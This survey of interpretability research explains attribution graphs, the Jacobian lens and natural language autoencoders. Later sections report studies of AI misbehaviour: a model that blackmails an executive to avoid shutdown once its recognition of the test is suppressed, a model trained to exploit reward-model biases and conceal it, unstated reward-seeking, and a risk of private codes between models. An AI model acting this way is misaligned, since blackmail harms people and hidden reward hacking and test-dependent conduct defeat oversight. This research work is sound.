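Arithmetic lets researchers check a feature's label more thoroughly, because they can run every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. The graph for 36 + 59 contains the two pathways described earlier. In one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for the final digits lead, through a lookup feature for 6 and 9, to features for sums ending in 5.

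The lookup step follows from how features work. Before the threshold, a feature's input is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. Writing this input as $g$, we get

$$g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)$$

because both sides contain the same four amounts. Imagine a feature that detects sums of 5 in a single step, so that 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed its threshold. Then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too, and the feature wrongly fires for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature for a sum therefore needs earlier features that detect particular combinations of digits.

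The interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the whole final-digit pathway weakened, the rough-size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The experiment is better evidence that the two pathways are separate than it is for any explanation of the particular wrong digit. One possible explanation is that the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, but by the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, and the model answered 91.

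The lookup features may also come partly from the transcoder. In a later joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition do not show this helix. They suggest that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features, because transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

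### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

One cause of failure is frozen attention, as in the Aunt Sally example. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave it the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for its answer, "B", the main arrows come from the letter B and the text just after it. The graph does not show why the model attended to option B rather than the others.

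Another cause is that error terms have no incoming arrows. They influence other nodes, but nobody can trace where they came from or tell what they represent. When the researchers disguised a request for malware by scrambling its spelling and capitalization, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

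The labels and groups also depend on human judgment. Even with arithmetic, the researchers first thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common with vaguer concepts, such as subtly different kinds of refusal. They also wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A group labeled "say 'during'" may therefore contain different features on different prompts, and the researchers found no automatic method that could do all the grouping they needed. Predictions based on a graph about the effect of an intervention can also be wrong, especially many layers downstream.

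### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs. They calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow to identify which heads to examine, and used the pairs of features described in the last section to explain why a head attends to a position.

The second calculation is hard with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between neighboring layers, so each arrow passes through at most one layer of attention. Unlike in transcoder graphs, however, the influence that passes through an MLP is not linear, and it may hold only for the particular prompt.

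On the question about World War II, the researchers found a fairly small set of heads that carry the answer. These heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers weakened these features at option B and strengthened them at A or C, changing only what the heads use to decide where to attend. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism. The graph also suggests that the "correct answer" features come from combining 1945 with the end of the war. Error terms hid the information arriving from other tokens, so the researchers could only partly explain how the model recognizes the right date.

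The method can also show that several processes contribute to one answer. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). Some heads carry the change from small to large, and they respond partly to features for the idea of an opposite. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested synonyms of "petit" instead.

Other researchers have studied attention without building a whole graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the space in which an attention head compares two positions into a few components that people can interpret. A head attends strongly when features at the two positions align in these components. In 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread released HeadVis, an open-source tool for studying individual heads. It shows what a head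 does across a broad range of text, which can differ considerably from what it does on one kind of prompt.

### Circuits made of neurons

Error terms arise because a transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. A graph made of the model's own neurons would not need them, but most researchers have avoided neurons because many respond to unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly. Those comparisons used the entries of an MLP's output vector, which have no special meaning. Using the neurons inside the MLP, just after $\sigma$, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

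They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". To score the neurons, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match on the given input, then multiplied slopes by activations. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the lead of the correct verb over the wrong one, in logits, the circuit's faithfulness score is

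$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also checked that the preference disappeared when they removed the circuit and kept everything else. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the gap with SAE features.

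Explaining how the important neurons work together is much harder than listing them. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to get a faithfulness score above 0.8.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for chat. They found 257 important neurons by tracing and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, much like the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. But changing the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had high scores. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston.

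Changing the activation of one neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. This result supports the two-step route in a second model, using the model's own neurons instead of units from a dictionary. But even a small circuit may be hard to read. The researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons for their diagram, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

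### Tracing what makes a probe fire

The graphs so far start from an output token and work backward, so they can miss a concept that the model represents but does not use to predict that token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues "The platform". The model may predict the harmless word "removed" next, and a graph for that word may not include the features that respond to the message's toxicity.

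They therefore trace back from a probe's score instead of a token's logit, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. For each prompt, they compared the graph for the probe with the graph for the next token, and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. These are the results for toxicity and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
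|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

In the toxicity test, removing features chosen for their influence on the probe lowered the probe's score, as expected, but never changed the next token. The unchanged token suggests that the model can represent toxicity largely separately from choosing its next word. The separation is weaker for truthfulness. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph barely changed the truthfulness score.

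Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of the graphs is related to how accurate a probe is. They computed 35 statistics for the graphs at each layer, such as how much of the influence passes through a few nodes. A model trained on these statistics predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based on the layer alone.

### Learning which parts matter

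All these methods calculate a part's importance from a formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn it by trial and error instead. They give each internal part, such as a neuron or an attention head, a score $s_i$ that starts at zero. At each training step, they pick a random number $k$ of parts to keep and convert the scores to weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

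Here $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. A part with a weight of 0.9 keeps 90% of its own activation and takes the remaining 10% from a run on a contrasting prompt. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the answer to the original prompt. Because $k$ changes at every step, the method learns a single ranking that works for both small and large circuits.

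Its best version ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark averages a faithfulness score like the one above over circuits of many sizes, so a method whose circuits exactly matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favor the correct answer far more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen if a circuit omits parts of the model that normally suppress the correct answer, such as the feature Lindsey and colleagues found that makes "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges this flaw in the benchmark and adds a measure based on how often circuits of each size still favor the correct answer. The method also does well on that measure.

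The paper argues that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to its method, because the method optimizes the task directly instead of following the rules for dividing credit that the theorem covers. That seems right, but the method still only ranks parts, and someone has to find out what concept, if any, each part represents.

### Open tools and replications

Several groups have rebuilt Anthropic's method for models whose weights are public. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship program released a library called Circuit Tracer, which supports models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the nonprofit EleutherAI released another, called Attribute. According to the joint report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia, which lets people trace a prompt without setting up their own hardware. In Gemma 2 2B, the prompt "The state containing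 Dallas has its capital in" activates Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", but there are also shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have found the same pattern in models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Other replications gave less tidy results. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some features respond only when the first year ends in a number near 11, and promote larger numbers. Others promote large numbers whatever the first year is. One promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. This account differs somewhat from an earlier one based on other methods. The joint report suggests that some features are probably narrow because of how transcoders learn, and that comparing graphs for many prompts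 could give a more general picture.

Training cross-layer transcoders still takes a lot of computation and storage. Each feature needs a separate set of weights for every later layer, so the total grows with the square of the number of layers. Storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can process them in smaller batches. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs at larger scale. Ordinary transcoders need fewer computing resources, and in the joint report's tests on GPT-2 they did worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically.

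Reading the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Birardi and Paulo try to automate this step in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Faster reading would also help because each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but to learn how it adds any two numbers, someone has to compare many graphs and find what they have in common.

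## Concepts the model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens finds concepts in a model's activations and takes much less compute than training transcoders. It converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. These words come from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to label the concepts.

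### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The J-lens builds on an older method called the logit lens. It takes the model's last table, $W_U$, which produces the logits, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, norm is the model's rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the model but often produces gibberish at earlier layers, which may represent the same concept along a different direction.

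The J-lens corrects for this by estimating how a change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer. If we change the activation at position $t$ very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that describes this effect. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number in the final activation changes as we change the $j$th number at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

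$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\, t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\, t}} \right]$$

The average covers many starting positions $t$, the same and later positions $t'$, and 1,000 samples of text with 128 tokens each. The lens then applies the average table before the model's own last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell \, h_\ell)\big)$$

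Averaging over prompts separates what a concept generally makes the model more likely to say from what it leads to on one prompt. Suppose strengthening the spider concept raises the score of "spider" by 1 on each of four prompts, and raises "eight" by 3 only on the one that asks how many legs a spider has. On that prompt, "eight" rises more than "spider", but averaged over all four, "spider" rises by 1 and "eight" by 0.75. In the team's tests, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens, and more data helped modestly.

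These tests used six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though the difference was small on two, including the two-step factual questions. The researchers also tested the tuned lens, which uses a table for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. It tended to list the eventual answer from early layers onward and miss the intermediate concepts. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in most layers, but Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they want to find what leads to the answer.

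*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is only one prompt, but it shows the kind of difference the larger tests measured.

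### Swapping spider for ant

A word can appear on the list without affecting the answer, so the researchers also intervened. At each layer, the J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. To swap two concepts, we put their directions side by side in a table $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde{c} - c)$$

The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of each direction in the activation $h$, and $\tilde{c}$ is the same pair in reverse order. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the right amounts even if the directions overlap. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new activation contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

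Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, it answered "6". They also tried a rhyming couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens listed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

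Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test on 50 two-step factual prompts, picking each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap is hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, as it partly did on the Dallas prompt, or the J-lens direction may capture only part of the concept.

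A swap might also succeed because the "spider" direction happens to contain some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at different layers. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

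The evidence from another model is weaker. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the J-lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. His results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on two-step questions, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. If so, the test could not distinguish two-step reasoning from a direct association.

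### One country, several questions

If a model uses the same representation of France to answer different questions about the country, replacing that representation should change all the answers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of France with its representation of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the answer about currency changed to the yuan. It argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had a separate representation of France for each kind of question.

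The wider test gave mixed results. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question, or 192 trials in all. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, none of the 48 number swaps did, and months and animals together accounted for the other 34 successes in 96 trials.

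Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers without using anything the lens can find, or it may represent them along directions that don't match those of the number tokens. The France example shows that several later computations can share one representation of a concept, but this isn't true of every concept.

### The part of a concept that the lens covers

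These experiments alter directions that the J-lens found. A model's full representation of a concept may include much more than these directions, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of the representation's effect the lens captures. This required dividing an activation into a part that the J-lens covers and a remainder.

The division is not straightforward, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so different combinations of J-lens directions can give the same activation. For example, the three directions in the plane from the earlier example add up to zero, so $v_1$ and $2v_1 + v_2 + v_3$ are the same vector. The researchers therefore allow only a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, and only positive amounts of each. They call the set of all activations that we can build this way the J-space. The J-space part of an activation is the closest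 match in that set, and the remainder is what is left.

For each of 90 two-step prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations from other prompts that imply China and subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance of this representation. They then swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept:

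| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Only the J-space part | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect on these answers also passed through the J-space. Later layers could use the remainder to work out the concept again and write it back into the J-space, so the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an ordinary run. The success rate then fell from 28% to 6%.

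They found a similar division when they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Changing the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while a change of the same size to the remaining part did so in 5%.

Some of this advantage follows from how the method works. Four other contributors to the commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, point out that the J-lens is likely to find directions with large effects inside the model, because it selects them for their influence on what the model says. They accept that the model has a set of representations it can report and reason with, but are not convinced that these form a single system. Some might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms. The paper's title alludes to a theory of consciousness. The commentators disagree about how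 close the parallel is, and Anthropic says the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

### Spanish passages and French answers

The J-space part seems to matter for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never names. They asked it to name the language, use the language to answer another question, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. In each case, they swapped the true language's J-lens direction with another language's at the tokens of the question.

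| Task, for a Spanish passage | Before the swap | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed essentially every answer that required the model to name or reason about the language. It had little effect on how the model continued the passage or detected the odd sentence. Yet the name of the language appeared in the J-lens at similar rates for all these tasks, so a word on the J-lens list may play no part in what the model is doing.

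The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still pick up Spanish from its words. The result therefore shows only that fluent continuation doesn't depend on the J-lens representation of "Spanish" at the question, and the model must still represent the language somewhere.

A model can also use information that never appears in the J-lens. Earlier work showed that Claude tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break lines at a consistent width. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage with regular line breaks, almost no number words appeared in the lists, but the model still broke the lines in about the right place. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the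 same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", even though the model never wrote the number.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position, except for words that the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. The model also did much better on math problems if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. These results suggest a division between flexible reasoning and routine processing, but Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which category a new task will fall into.

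### Intermediate results without the steps between them

On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In the J-lens, 21 reaches the top of the list first, then 42 and finally 49, matching the order of the calculation.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 help show how these numbers are connected. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because the model had different operations left to perform on it. The researchers also found a direction for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

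This is good evidence that 21 leads to 42 and that 42 leads to 49. It doesn't show how the model doubles a number, or which attention heads and MLPs perform the calculations. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition appears to happen outside the J-space. The researchers also drew an attribution graph with J-lens directions as its nodes, but most of the influence on the answer passed through unlabeled remainders. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens mainly in the first group.

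There may be exceptions. Nanda and two colleagues noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in Qwen's J-lens lists for ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognized the pun in the test sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it could miss the joke and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast. The tokens may represent an attempt to work out what a sentence means, which is closer to an operation than to an intermediate result. They may also just indicate confusion. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

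### Short words and noisy layers

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", the practice of planting text to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words, and "blackmail" appears as "black". The lists also have no grammar, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, they don't show how the model relates these concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that lead naturally to the word and averaged the model's activations just before it would appear. The J-lens found fewer intermediate concepts as the words for them grew longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length tested. In one case, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in the model's activations changed its answer about the nationality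 of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer instead of an intermediate concept, and it can find only words that researchers have chosen in advance. Other methods describe an activation in whole sentences, but they take more compute and their descriptions are more likely to include invented details.

In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or an average slope is too crude to describe the effect of so many later layers. Some lists in the middle layers also make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

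Even where the lens works well, the J-space explains at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* cautions that this figure is not a share of the model's dimensions or information. Most of what varies in the residual stream therefore lies outside the lists, including much of what the model needs for grammar and formatting.

Researchers have already improved the calculation. A variant called the R-lens aims to make readings from early layers more faithful by replacing ordinary slopes with layerwise relevance propagation, an older attribution method. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, includes this change and also addresses the noise from token positions whose erratic slopes distort the average. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians with learned weights,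 which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It then filters out words that appear on the lists for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, although the company asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### From word lists to investigations

The lists can suggest explanations that an investigator had not considered. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team, and it ignored them in its reply. While the model was reading the results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt at manipulation. This example impressed Nanda because that explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading.

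Such an explanation is harder to confirm. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. They conclude that recognizing the test was one reason for the model's good behavior. Nanda suggests a less interesting possibility. The intervention may partly have just stopped the model from writing words like "test", and the absence of those words may have changed what it did next.

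Nanda's replication of the paper's other experiments on Qwen also had mixed results. The J-lens found intermediate concepts in prompts that were multilingual or contained typos, and swapping these concepts changed the answers. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. Nanda still considers the main findings convincing and plans to try the method on Google's Gemini models. However, Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lists to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

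## Translating internal states into sentences

Unlike a J-lens list, a sentence can express how the model relates the words in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short passages of English.

### From an activation to text and back

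An NLA consists of two language models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of an ordinary token's vector, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only this description and produces an estimate of the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into the estimate.

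If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to small errors more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

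$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E} \, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E} \, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the model, it writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking at each point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*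 reports that an outside test of Anthropic's public NLAs on new data gave 0.712.

The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the writing style it sets keep the text in normal English. The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

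Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that anyone can try NLAs for two open models on the website Neuronpedia. Using NLAs on a large scale takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and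 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had a plan. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers as an answer. This is better evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using. But the model's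 behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

### Tracing odd behavior to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. One such message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations the researchers examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

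This led the researchers to suspect a mistake in the training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The discovery supports the hypothesis about the behavior's origin that the researchers drew from the NLA's descriptions. It is weaker evidence for the descriptions' more detailed account, that the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker.

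The auditing test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An AI agent then had to work out why the model behaved strangely. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with NLAs found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

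NLAs helped, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of these attempts. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. Agents that could search all the training data mostly looked in the later part, and NLAs improved their success rate. NLAs did not help agents that could search only the early part, where the invented study was easy to find. The NLA had not been trained on documents about the study, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights held some knowledge of them. In a real audit, a developer could also start the NLA from a copy of the model, but this makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much from what was already in the verbalizer's weights.

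### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read, which researchers call confabulation. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description. Haiku then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. On a passage about the Joseon dynasty, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the passage did not mention.

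*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that claims about the general theme were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about details. This may be partly because broad claims are easier to get right. The training objective also does little to correct wrong details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Naming the wrong book about the right dynasty apparently still helps the reconstructor get close to the original activation. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

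A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers found this by describing each of the last ten tokens of a passage separately and counting how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. This makes sense if neighboring activations share information about the passage, while the verbalizer invents different details each time. But repetition can't expose a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently. In practice, the researchers read descriptions for recurring themes and then check them by other means.

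*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more worrying result. It reports experiments that altered the summaries used to warm-start an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. In one experiment, every summary ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. This sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 main training steps, presumably because it took up space and didn't help rebuild activations. In another, nearly all the statements in the summaries were deliberately false. After the main training, this NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 explained by a normally trained one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

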